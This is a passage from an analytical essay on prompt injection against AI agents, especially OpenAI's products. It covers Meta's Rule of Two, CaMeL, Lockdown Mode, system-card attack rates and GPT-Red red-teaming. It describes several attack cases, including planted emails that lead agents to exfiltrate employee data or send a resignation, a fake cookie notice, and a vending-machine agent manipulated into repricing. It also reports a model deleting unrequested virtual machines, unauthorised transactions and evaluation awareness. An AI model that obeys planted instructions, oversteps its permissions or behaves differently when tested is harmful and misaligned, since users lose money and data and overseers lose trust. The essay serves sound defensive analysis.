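The trifecta covers only data theft. Hidden text in a shared document could also make an agent delete a folder, cancel a booking or order something from the attacker's shop, which would harm the user even if no private data leaked.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases too. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

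- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it changes state or communicates externally.

Changing state means altering anything outside the conversation, much like a write action. Meta adapted the idea from the trifecta and from a 2019 rule in *Chromium Docs* for the Chromium browser (Willison, 2025). Under that rule, code may combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

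An agent that needs all three of Meta's properties in one session should not work autonomously. It needs a person's approval or "another reliable means of validation". The travel assistant in Meta's example reads the web and knows the user's private details, so a person confirms every booking and the agent may not visit web addresses it has composed itself. An agent can also change configuration partway through a task. For example, it could research on the open web, then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens a company's internal systems. It must lose that ability first because hostile text from the web may still be in its context.

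Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, liked Meta's rule because it included state changes. He objected to the diagram, which labelled each pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without it can change only things that don't matter much to its user. Meta also replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

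Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection but makes the rule stricter than it first appears. An agent that can change something important has access to a sensitive system, so it has both B and C. It therefore shouldn't read untrusted content without supervision, a restriction that applies to nearly every agent that shops, makes bookings or answers email.

Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a request blindly, and that the rule is poorly suited to background work, where asking a person is disruptive or ineffective. In Anthropic's trial, paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands, which suggests that human approval is a weak substitute for removing one of the three properties.

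### OpenAI's products compared

The table applies both frameworks to OpenAI's products. Several entries mention Safe Url, which, according to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), checks whether information from a conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If Safe Url finds any, ChatGPT either shows it to the user and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way.

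| Product | Private data or sensitive systems | Untrusted content | Ways to send data or change things | Safeguards, and the part each acts on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, logged out | Little beyond the user's request | Web pages | Web requests and forms | Logged-out mode (private data); Safe Url (sending) |
| Atlas, logged in | Every signed-in account | Web pages, and messages in those accounts | Forms, messages and orders | Confirmations and watch mode (sending and changes); Safe Url (sending) |
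| ChatGPT with a read-only email connector | The mailbox | Any email the user receives | None through the connector, but web requests if ChatGPT can also browse | Read-only tools (changes); Safe Url (sending) |
| Developer mode | Whatever the connected servers hold | Tool results and descriptions | Write tools, and the data in any call to a server | Confirmation before writes (changes) |
| Dots | Connected apps, memory and signed-in sites | Email, documents and web pages | Few during background research; many when the dot acts | Read-only research, a separate check and user approval (sending and changes) |
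| ChatGPT Wallet | The power to pay | Shop pages | Orders | Hidden card number (private data); approval with a security check (changes); single-purchase token (size of the loss) |

Every product in the table reads untrusted content, and no safeguard listed there prevents that. An agent that could read only trusted pages would be of little use for shopping or research. Logged-out Atlas is the only entry that cannot access most of the user's private data. For the other products, OpenAI relies mainly on controlling what the agent sends or changes.

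The email connector gives ChatGPT access to private data and untrusted content, but it can't send email. If ChatGPT can also open web pages, it has an outbound channel, because an attacker can ask it to visit an address that contains something from the mailbox. Whether a product has the trifecta therefore depends on all the tools available in a conversation, and a user can complete it by turning on one more feature.

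Dots have properties A and B during background research and gain C once they act. If a dot still has what it read when it acts, research and action count as one session under Meta's rule, and that session needs supervision. OpenAI provides that supervision through user approval of sensitive actions and the separate check. The check satisfies the rule only if it is reliable, and the list of parts doesn't show whether it is.

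### Lowering the odds and limiting the damage

OpenAI's training and monitors make each attack less likely to succeed, but an attacker can make up for that by trying more often. A network restriction works equally well no matter how many emails the attacker sends.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between defences that rely on what a model has learned, which give no hard guarantee, and those enforced by software outside the model. Willison's case for preferring enforced limits also draws on work by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who defeated 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to each one.

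Enforced limits have a different weakness, since each protects only against the harm it was built for. A payment token can stop a shop from charging twice but not from selling the wrong teapot, and a network restriction doesn't stop an agent from deleting files. Training is less dependable but covers more, because a model that ignores a planted instruction avoids whatever harm that instruction would have caused. OpenAI therefore has good reason to use both, though only enforced limits let it promise that a particular kind of damage won't happen.

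### How CaMeL separates instructions from data

CaMeL, a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, is meant to limit the damage while letting the agent keep its tools. Willison called it the first credible defence he had seen that didn't just add more AI, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). He had some stake in it, because CaMeL extends his 2023 proposal to divide the work between two models.

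Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and the meeting notes contain Bob's address.

1. A planning model receives the request but never sees the notes. It writes a short program that opens the notes, extracts the document's name and Bob's address, fetches the document and emails it.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the notes to a second model, which has no tools and returns only the name and address.
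3. The software tags both values with where they came from and who may read them. It doesn't show them to the planning model.
4. Before each tool call, the software checks the tags against a policy. It might send the document to a known address, but ask the user about an unfamiliar one.

If someone hides an instruction to delete every file in the notes, it has no effect, because the program has no step for deleting files and the model that reads the notes can't call tools. Hidden text could still make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains that dividing the models protects the sequence of actions, while the tags and policies protect the data passed to each action.

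### What CaMeL costs

The planning model has to write the program before anyone has read the notes. That works for Bob's document, but not for "do whatever this morning's emails ask", because the emails determine the steps. One task in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) was to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planner wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so an attacker could get around the separation when policies were off. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

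Estimates of how many tasks agents can complete under the CaMeL defense vary widely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives its original completion rate as 67% on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, chat and travel tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks in its version of that benchmark but completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw, a rival design, completed 59. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, with a task score of 27.5%. A filter called PromptArmor reduced the rate only to 7.5% but scored 90% on tasks.

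Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion less with stronger models. On 112 multi-step professional tasks, it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They ran CaMeL without policies, and adding them might have blocked more tasks.

Some of the variation probably comes from the setup. CaMeL's planner needs the format of each tool's results in advance, whereas an ordinary agent can adapt to the results as they arrive. Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to the tool descriptions. Researchers on both sides also have a stake in the results, since SecureClaw competes with CaMeL, and Ilia Shumailov, who worked with Peters-Gill, helped design CaMeL. But every comparison with an undefended agent or a rival showed a substantial loss of usefulness.

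The drawback is more serious for agents that operate a screen, as Operator did. Such an agent normally looks at the page before each click, but CaMeL's planner must never see the page. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner prepare for whatever might happen, such as a cookie notice or a failed click. Its programs averaged about 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches on AgentDojo. Of the 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without the defence, the protected version completed 28% on the first attempt and 57% within five attempts.

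An attacker could also mislead the protected agent without adding steps to its plan. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The plan already included dealing with cookie notices, so the agent clicked the fake one and went to a site the attacker controlled. Policies help less here than with email because "click at this position" could mean closing a notice or transferring money.

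CaMeL's protection can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction. The coordinating agent treated the database's contents as data, but included the summary in its request to the agent that sent messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. The researchers fixed this by sending instructions and data between agents separately, though this caused a further small drop in completed tasks.

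A company that adopts CaMeL also has to write and maintain policies for every tool. When a recipient is unfamiliar, the system may have to ask the user for approval, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which Willison quotes, says general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. CaMeL's results are consistent with that view, because its guarantee is strongest for tasks whose steps someone can specify in advance.

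### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

In its March 2026 post, OpenAI argued that the most effective prompt injections had come to resemble social engineering, in which a fraudster deceives a person into doing something harmful. Early attacks gave the model an order, and newer ones add a believable reason to follow it.

OpenAI's example is an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It begins as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, with a list of tasks that includes finding an employee's name and address in the inbox. The email then says that the user's assistant has full authorisation to process employee profiles and should submit the details to a "compliance validation system" at a public address.

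The attack worked half the time in testing. The user had asked ChatGPT to research that day's emails and check every source that might have information about the new employee process. This request made the attacker's instruction look like part of the job, so the 50% figure is not an estimate of how often such emails work in general. But a busy manager could plausibly make the same request.

According to OpenAI, filters that classify incoming text as safe or malicious usually miss attacks like this. A filter would have to know whether the company really had such a compliance system, so the task is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. OpenAI concluded that it should design systems to limit the damage when an agent is deceived.

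OpenAI compared the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will lie to the worker, so the company's software limits how much the worker can give away. OpenAI looks for equivalent limits by identifying where an attacker can influence the agent and which of its abilities would then become dangerous. It wrote that potentially dangerous actions and transmissions of sensitive data should not happen "silently or without appropriate safeguards".

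This is close to Willison's position, and it is a better basis for design than relying on the model to detect every trick. But a refund limit works because the company can afford to lose the occasional refund. A user who has sent a bank statement to a stranger can't cap the loss in the same way. The protections OpenAI described in detail, such as Safe Url, also mostly address data leaving the conversation. For an agent that edits records or books travel, the nearest equivalent to a refund limit might be a cap on how many records it can change in an hour, or a delay before a booking becomes final.

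Willison had already raised another problem with comparing agents to people. When OpenAI's Stuckey said in 2025 that users should eventually be able to trust the agent as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, Willison replied that he would lend a friend his logged-in browser only because the friend would face consequences for abusing it, which an agent does not. OpenAI expects a sufficiently intelligent model to resist social engineering better than a person does, but says using one may not always be feasible or cost-effective.

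### Lockdown Mode

OpenAI had taken its strictest step to limit damage a month earlier. Its *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a setting, at first only for organisations, that blocks routes for data to leave ChatGPT regardless of what the model does.

In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT can browse only copies of web pages that OpenAI has already stored. If hidden text causes the model to request a web address containing the user's salary, no request leaves OpenAI's network, so the attacker's server never receives the salary. The hidden text can still reach the model through a stored page or an uploaded file and make its answer wrong.

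Users give up a great deal for this protection. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, search results may be out of date or missing, and ChatGPT can't retrieve images from the web or download files. Deep research, agent mode, Finances and shopping agents don't work. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and write actions in apps where these conflict with its protections. A user can switch it off for a single chat, which makes these losses easier to tolerate but restores the risk for that chat.

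OpenAI wrote that it disables some features entirely when it can't give "strong deterministic guarantees of data safety". Agent mode is one of those features, which implies that OpenAI couldn't give such guarantees for the agent.

Organisations have more choice because their administrators decide which apps work in Lockdown Mode. OpenAI advises against write actions whose results an attacker might see. For example, an agent that can edit a public page can publish private data there without contacting the attacker's server. OpenAI warns that even with sensible settings, data might leak through an enabled app or an unforeseen combination of features. Lockdown Mode also doesn't change Codex's network access.

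Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, praised Lockdown Mode for removing a part of the trifecta without relying on another AI model that an attacker could mislead. He pointed out that its existence implies ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined data thief. Stuckey answered that the mode suits people at higher risk because of who they are, what they work on or what data they hold, for whom losing features is worthwhile. OpenAI said in its announcement that most users didn't need it.

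Both can be right, since most people are unlikely to attract a determined attacker. But an attacker can send the same email to a million people without targeting anyone in particular, so a user's prominence only partly indicates their risk.

At the same time, OpenAI introduced "Elevated Risk" labels, a milder response that warns users about a danger and lets them accept it. OpenAI promised to remove a label once security advances had "sufficiently mitigated those risks for general use", but gave no measure of what would be sufficient.

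### Possible attacks and frequent attacks

Willison's argument shows that an attack path exists without relying on actual thefts, so a long period without known thefts doesn't refute it. The same reasoning can show that a path is closed, whereas a series of failed attacks can't, because the next attacker may try something new. But that conclusion is only as reliable as the description of the product, and Peters-Gill and colleagues found their leak in a connection between agents that were each secure alone.

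The theory doesn't include an estimate of how often attackers use the path. The expected harm depends on how many people try, how often they succeed and how much each success harms the victim. Logged-in Atlas and a dot both have all three parts of the trifecta, but the risk could differ greatly between them because they have different safeguards and their users ask for different things. In November 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to a significant extent, which is consistent with Willison's argument. OpenAI could reasonably launch agents it accepted were open to theft if it had good evidence that attacks were rare or seldom worked, and that users gained enough to justify the remaining risk.

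## OpenAI's own tests of its agents

OpenAI can measure how often attacks on its agents succeed before release by attacking the agents itself, though it can learn how often other people attack them only by watching the products in use. Since Operator, it has published results from such tests, mostly in system cards, along with tests of how often the agents make mistakes when nobody is attacking them.

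### Operator's first results

Before adding safeguards, OpenAI tested Operator's model on 100 tasks like those it expected from users, such as buying things and managing email. The model made 13 errors that caused at least some nuisance. Users could have undone eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were harder to reverse or potentially serious: the misdirected email, the misdated medication reminder, two bulk removals of email labels, and a wrong food order.

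OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced this risk by about 90%, which would leave roughly one such error in 200 tasks. In a larger test of 607 tasks, the agent asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases that needed it. OpenAI presumably assumed in its 90% estimate that users notice a mistake when the agent asks about it, but most testers in Anthropic's trial approved even an obviously dangerous command.

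Operator also refused 97% of harmful tasks, such as buying illicit items. In a later comparison, OpenAI found that the original Operator wrongly refused 30% of acceptable tasks, compared with 13% for o3 Operator.

To test for prompt injection, OpenAI collected 31 scenarios in which some earlier version of the model had followed planted instructions. With no mitigations, the model was susceptible in 62% of them. Adding instructions to its prompt lowered this to 47%, and the final model was susceptible in 23%. OpenAI reviewed the remaining failures by hand and considered only one truly concerning.

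The injection monitor caught that one. This second model examined the screen while Operator worked and paused the task if it detected a possible attack. In a test of 77 attempts from red-teaming sessions, it missed only one, a borderline case that had not worked on Operator. It also flagged 46 of 13,704 harmless screens, or about one in 300, which seems tolerable.

OpenAI said that after testers discovered new attacks in one session, it raised the monitor's recall from 79% to 99% in a day. This is good evidence that the company could respond quickly, but the 79% may be a better guide to how the monitor would do against the next new attack, before an update.

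If the model and the monitor failed independently, an attack with a 23% chance of misleading the model and a 1% chance of escaping the monitor would do both about once in 430 attempts. With a 21% chance of escaping the monitor, it would do both about once in 21 attempts. Neither figure is a forecast, because the two tests used different attacks and a text that fools the model may also fool the monitor. Confirmations and watch mode would have stopped some of the attacks that got past both.

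### ChatGPT agent was worse at protecting data than o3 Operator

o3 Operator's susceptibility was 20% on the same 31 scenarios, an improvement of about one scenario. OpenAI left the monitor unchanged and called it the primary layer of defence. The new model asked for confirmation in 94% of the cases that needed it, including every financial transaction in the test.

OpenAI published results from new prompt injection tests of ChatGPT agent, and ran both versions of Operator on most of the tests for comparison. It reported how often each model resisted the attacks, so the attack success rates below are 100% minus OpenAI's figures.

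| Attack in the visual browser | Operator | o3 Operator | ChatGPT agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions on a page | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Stealing data already in the conversation | 25% | 20% | 22% |
| Stealing data the agent must first fetch | 42% | 25% | 33% |

ChatGPT agent was better than both predecessors at ignoring stray instructions, but worse than o3 Operator at protecting data. One in three attacks succeeded when the agent had to find private information before sending it. This weakness mattered more because the product's connectors gave the agent more private information to find.

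These figures are for the model alone. OpenAI had added monitors, confirmations and limits on the terminal, so the complete product was probably much harder to attack. Outsiders can't tell how much harder, because OpenAI didn't publish the recall of ChatGPT agent's monitors. It also didn't publish a rate for attacks that arrived through a connector. The agent resisted 99.5% of attacks in its text browser, but OpenAI had generated those examples synthetically, while the harder ones came from red-teaming.

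Small differences between system cards mean little. Operator's confirmation recall was 92% in its own card but 90.8% in ChatGPT agent's, and o3 Operator's was 94% in its own card but 92.1% in ChatGPT agent's, probably because the test or its grading had changed. OpenAI also thought ChatGPT agent's score of 91% was too low because of limitations in the test. Comparisons are safest within a single table, where OpenAI ran the models on the same cases at about the same time.

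### How to read an attack success rate

An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed, which is rarely true. An average success rate of 1% could instead mean that one attack in a hundred always works and the others never do. In that case, resending a failed email achieves nothing, but an attacker who finds the one that works can use it against everyone.

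Real models seem to fall between these extremes. VentureBeat reported that attacks on an Anthropic model without safeguards succeeded 17.8% of the time on one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Repetition helped attackers a great deal, but less than it would have if the attempts had been independent. In that case, the chance of success would have passed 99% after about 25 attempts.

The rates also measure different things. The rate for Operator was a share of scenarios, some later rates are shares of attempts, and others give the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts. A model can have a low rate per attempt but a much higher chance of at least one success in 15. None of these rates measures the chance that a user will suffer an attack on a given day, because the developer chooses hard cases and supplies the attacker.

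### Why fixed tests flatter the model

A fixed test contains attacks that someone has already found. The developer can raise the score by training the model to resist them, but attackers write new ones when the old ones fail.

In December 2025, OpenAI published its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) for the GPT-5.2 models, which had almost perfect scores on two prompt injection tests. One test used simulated email connectors and the other used function calls, another name for tool calls. But OpenAI had drawn both tests from its training data, and it warned that they didn't measure resistance to new attacks and would "overrepresent robustness".

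Later results confirmed the warning. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 0.568 on stronger attacks placed in search results and function calls, so about 43% of the attacks succeeded.

### Training a model to attack Atlas

Eleven days after the GPT-5.2 card, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described an adaptive test. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded when they work, to train a language model to attack Atlas's agent.

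The attacker first proposes hostile text, such as an email. A simulator works out what Atlas's agent would do after reading it and returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. The attacker can see where the agent began to treat the text as suspicious, rewrite it and try again several times before settling on a final version. Over many rounds of training, the attacker learns which strategies work. OpenAI then trains the agent to resist the successful attacks, uses them to improve the monitors and other safeguards, and runs the attacker against the new version.

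In OpenAI's main example, an attacker put an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. The user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply. While working on this, the agent read the email, took the instructions as the user's own, and sent the resignation instead of writing the reply.

The example is frightening because the user's request was so ordinary. Most earlier automated testing had found simpler failures, such as making a model print a certain phrase. OpenAI says the attacker could steer an agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and that it found strategies that had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

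OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's full reasoning, an advantage outsiders don't have. This supports OpenAI's hope of finding attacks before criminals do. The company had already given all Atlas users a model trained against the new attacks. The method was promising, but OpenAI published no success rates from before or after that training, so its post doesn't show how much safer Atlas had become.

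In the same post, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams and social engineering, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and that it aimed to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is a sensible aim, and other forms of security also work this way. But if some attacks will always succeed, OpenAI needs to decide what success rate is low enough for each permission.

### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) announced a stronger attacker, also called GPT-Red. The attacker learned by playing against a group of defending models, which were rewarded for resisting attacks while still finishing their tasks. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find better attacks. OpenAI kept it for internal use and trained GPT-5.6 against it.

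GPT-Red produced the best evidence that earlier tests had understated the danger. OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack GPT-5.1 in the same scenarios, which differed from those in GPT-Red's training. The humans succeeded in 13% of the scenarios and GPT-Red in 84%. Human testing alone would therefore have greatly understated the risk from an attacker as skilled as GPT-Red.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an agent that ran a vending machine in its office. GPT-Red practised on a simulated copy, then attacked the real one. It got the agent to cut an expensive item's price to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents too, and cancel another customer's order. The company Andon Labs built the agent, so the result doesn't measure ChatGPT. But it shows that an attacker can prepare in a simulation and succeed against the real system, even when the agent is permitted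 to do little more than run a small shop.

### Results up to GPT-6 Astra

Attack success rates have fallen steeply since then. The table converts OpenAI's scores to attack success rates. Each column uses different attacks, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

| Model | Known attacks in connectors | Stronger attacks in search and function calls | GPT-Red's indirect attacks, per attempt | Gray Swan's attacks, within 15 attempts |
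|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 35.1% | 57.7% | – | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.9% | 43.2% | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | 30.3% | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | Not given | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0% | 9.0% | 3.77% | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Test retired | Test retired | 0.21% | 8.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's best result, which is not in the table, was against GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to make the model break its developer's rules. Sol failed against only 0.05% of them. Indirect attacks matter more for an agent that reads email, because they come from text written by someone else. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the failure rates for indirect attacks on all three GPT-5.6 models. The smallest, Luna, did slightly better than Sol, at 2.94%.

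OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the latest results. OpenAI retired the two older tests because recent models scored too close to perfect for the tests to distinguish between them. This was clearly true of the connectors test, but on search and function calls, GPT-5.6 Sol still failed 9% of the time in the last published results, and OpenAI gave no score for Astra.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, supplied 1,810 selected attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. Because they came from outside OpenAI, these attacks are an especially useful test. Astra's failure rate per attempt was about one-eighteenth of GPT-5.6 Sol's on GPT-Red's attacks, but its chance of failing at least once in 15 attempts on Gray Swan's was still about a third of Sol's. The difference between per-attempt and 15-attempt rates explains little of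 this gap. If attempts were independent, Gray Swan's figures would correspond to failure rates of about 2.1% per attempt for Sol and 0.6% for Astra, which is only a three- to fourfold improvement.

A likely reason is that OpenAI trained Astra against automated attackers like GPT-Red, so its training resembled one test more than the other. The improvement on Gray Swan's attacks is still large, which suggests that the training also helped against unfamiliar attacks. But Gray Swan had collected its attacks by April 2026, months before Astra's release. An attacker who could study Astra and adapt might succeed more than 8.5% of the time.

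GPT-Red also has blind spots. According to the research paper *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo, Kandpal and colleagues, 2026), it had trained less on attacks that use images or several turns of conversation. An agent that works from screenshots can encounter hostile text in an image, and an attacker posing as a colleague can send a friendly email days before making a harmful request.

### Spending and sharing without permission

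Newer models didn't become steadily better at asking for approval. According to the PDF edition of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), GPT-5.5 asked before every financial transaction in the test, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked before 98%. In a more general test of confirmations, all the models since GPT-5.2 scored between 91% and 94%. Operator originally scored 92%, but on a different test.

OpenAI also found that in coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though rarely overall. In one case, an OpenAI employee allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted files. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might be lost.

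For the Astra card, OpenAI built harder tests in simulated workplaces, where instructions were ambiguous and similar files were easy to confuse. Each task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the models with and without a confirmation policy, written guidance on when to stop and ask.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
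|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised outside messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy, which users get by default, made a big difference to Sol. Even with it, Sol made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of these deliberately difficult tests, although it had asked before 98% of transactions in the easier one. OpenAI published the harder results on 3 September 2026, nine days after it let ChatGPT Work's cloud browser sign in to websites. In August, users deciding whether to trust a GPT-5.6 agent with their accounts had only the easier test's result.

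### Testing dots

On the day it launched dots, OpenAI added an appendix about them to the Astra card. The appendix contains the most thorough published tests of any OpenAI agent. Some of the tests cover risks that hardly existed for Operator, such as a dot reading new email all day or continuing a task after the user has withdrawn permission.

In the first injection test, OpenAI sent dots 500 emails per run, including 166 attacks written by GPT-Red. Some attacks were meant to obtain private information and others to divert payments. GPT-Red had information about the dot's confirmation policy and tools. None of the 16,600 attack emails sent over 100 runs succeeded.

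A mailbox in which a third of the messages are attacks might make a dot unusually cautious. The second test avoided this problem by giving the dot each attack with no record of the earlier ones. GPT-Red wrote one email and repeatedly revised it based on the dot's responses. In 100 such series, GPT-Red made 2,638 valid attempts, and again none succeeded.

The absence of successful attacks doesn't show that the success rate is zero. If an attack has probability *p* of working, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 3/*n*. For 2,638 attempts, that would rule out rates above roughly 0.11%. But attempts in the same series are variations on one email, so it is safer to count 100 series than 2,638 attempts. The limit is then about 3% per series. A persistent attacker of this kind could succeed against a dot in one series out of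 50, and OpenAI would still have had a reasonable chance of seeing no successes.

Human testers posed as coworkers, marketplace websites and other agents, and tried dots with both broad and narrow instructions. Attacks using hidden instructions or hostile attachments generally failed, as did attempts to send data from an OpenAI address to a Gmail account. But in early tests, the testers found problems with how dots shared sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI changed the confirmation policy and retested selected scenarios, including some in which the user had told the dot never to ask permission.

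Some vulnerabilities remained at launch. OpenAI considered the launch appropriate because exploiting them typically took a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions or advanced techniques, and testers often couldn't reproduce the attacks. This argument is reasonable, but it is natural to give permissive instructions to an agent that OpenAI advertises as able to handle everything.

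Dots responded correctly to explicit changes of permission in all 17 test cases. They had more trouble keeping tasks separate. When five other tasks came between the first and last in a series, dots went moderately beyond their authority in 8.6% of samples, for instance by carrying information from one task into an unrelated one. With ten tasks in between, they did so in 19.7%. OpenAI saw no severe breaches, and setting an explicit reasoning budget improved results on the longer test. But an always-on agent will soon have done far more than ten tasks, and OpenAI hasn't published a test long enough to show whether the rate keeps rising.

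It is also uncertain whether Astra behaves differently when it suspects a test. In a simulation of coding work at OpenAI, its reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 8.83% of runs, compared with 0.75% in the original work. OpenAI acknowledged this as a limitation of its alignment tests. It could also affect the tests of dots, since an agent that recognises a fake mailbox might be more careful with it than with a real one.

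### Did the tests cover each new permission?

| Expansion | Closest published test | What its results left out |
|---|---|---|
| Operator, January 2025 | Injections in the browser, confirmations and the monitor | Attacks that nobody had found yet |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Injections in both browsers, and confirmations | Attack rates for connectors and the terminal |
| Developer mode, September 2025 | Injections in function calls, in the GPT-5.2 card that December | Malicious servers |
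| Atlas, October 2025 | Automated attacks, described that December | Any success rate |
| Sign-in for the cloud browser, August 2026 | GPT-5.6's injection and confirmation tests | The browser's use of signed-in accounts |
| Dots, September 2026 | Attack emails, changing permissions and series of tasks | Success rates for human attackers |
| ChatGPT Wallet, November 2026 | Human testing of dots on shopping tasks, and Astra's unauthorised transactions | Wallet's approval screen |

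Operator and dots are the only products in the table for which OpenAI published attack rates on launch day that covered most of what was new. For the others, it tested the underlying model or some of the new permissions, or published its results after people were already using the product. It may well have done more testing in private, as with Atlas, which it tested before launch without releasing rates.

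Wallet may not have had a system card. On 24 November, eleven days after Wallet's launch, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed eight recent documents, none about Wallet. The list went back to October, so it would probably have included a card published at launch, although OpenAI could have put test results elsewhere.

OpenAI published no pass mark for prompt injection before any of the launches, including ChatGPT agent's. For biology, the Astra card lists test scores that OpenAI uses to judge whether a model has reached "High" capability, such as 80% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge. GPT-6 Sol scored 79.2%, so readers can see how close it came. Astra's 8.5% on Gray Swan's attacks is harder to judge, because OpenAI hasn't said whether 5% would have been required for a dot that reads email, or whether 20% would have been acceptable.

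Such a threshold would be hard to choose. A rate depends on the attacks in the test, and a company that commits to one number may be tempted to pick an easy test. OpenAI could partly address this by naming an outside test set and the number of attempts in advance, with stricter limits for agents that can send messages or spend money. It may already do something similar privately. Its leadership approved dots after an internal group reviewed a longer safeguards report, which OpenAI keeps confidential partly because the details could help attackers. Publishing a threshold would reveal much less than publishing the attacks.

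## Attacks by outside researchers

People outside OpenAI can't read its confidential safeguards report, but they can attack its models and products. Some have organised experiments with thousands of attempts to measure how often attacks succeed under conditions the organisers chose. Others have broken the protections of a live product, told OpenAI how, and published an account after the flaw was fixed. Such an account shows that an attack was possible, but not how often attackers would succeed or how many would try.

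### Adaptive attacks on twelve defences

When Willison argued for enforced limits, he cited *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 study of 12 published defences by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues. Most of the defences had stopped nearly all attacks in their inventors' tests. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues argue that those tests proved little because they used old attacks or general-purpose ones not adapted to the defence.

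The researchers adapted known attack methods to each defence. Their automated attackers repeatedly generated hostile text, recorded the protected model's response, scored the result and used the score to improve the text. The team also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences.

Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted text from the rest, had allowed as few as 1% of attacks in a fixed test but allowed more than 95% against the adaptive attacker. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist known attacks, rose from 2% to 96%. The researchers also tried four filters that scan text for injections, and even the most resistant, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. MELON, a defence that relies on a check the attacker doesn't know about, failed 76% of the time against an attacker who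 didn't know its design and 95% against one who did.

None of the 12 was a live OpenAI product. The attackers also had plenty of computing power and, when attacking the filters, could see a confidence score that ChatGPT wouldn't show an outsider. The study is therefore poor evidence of how often an attack on ChatGPT would work, but it is much more useful for interpreting strong results on a developer's own fixed test, such as the almost perfect scores OpenAI published for GPT-5.2.

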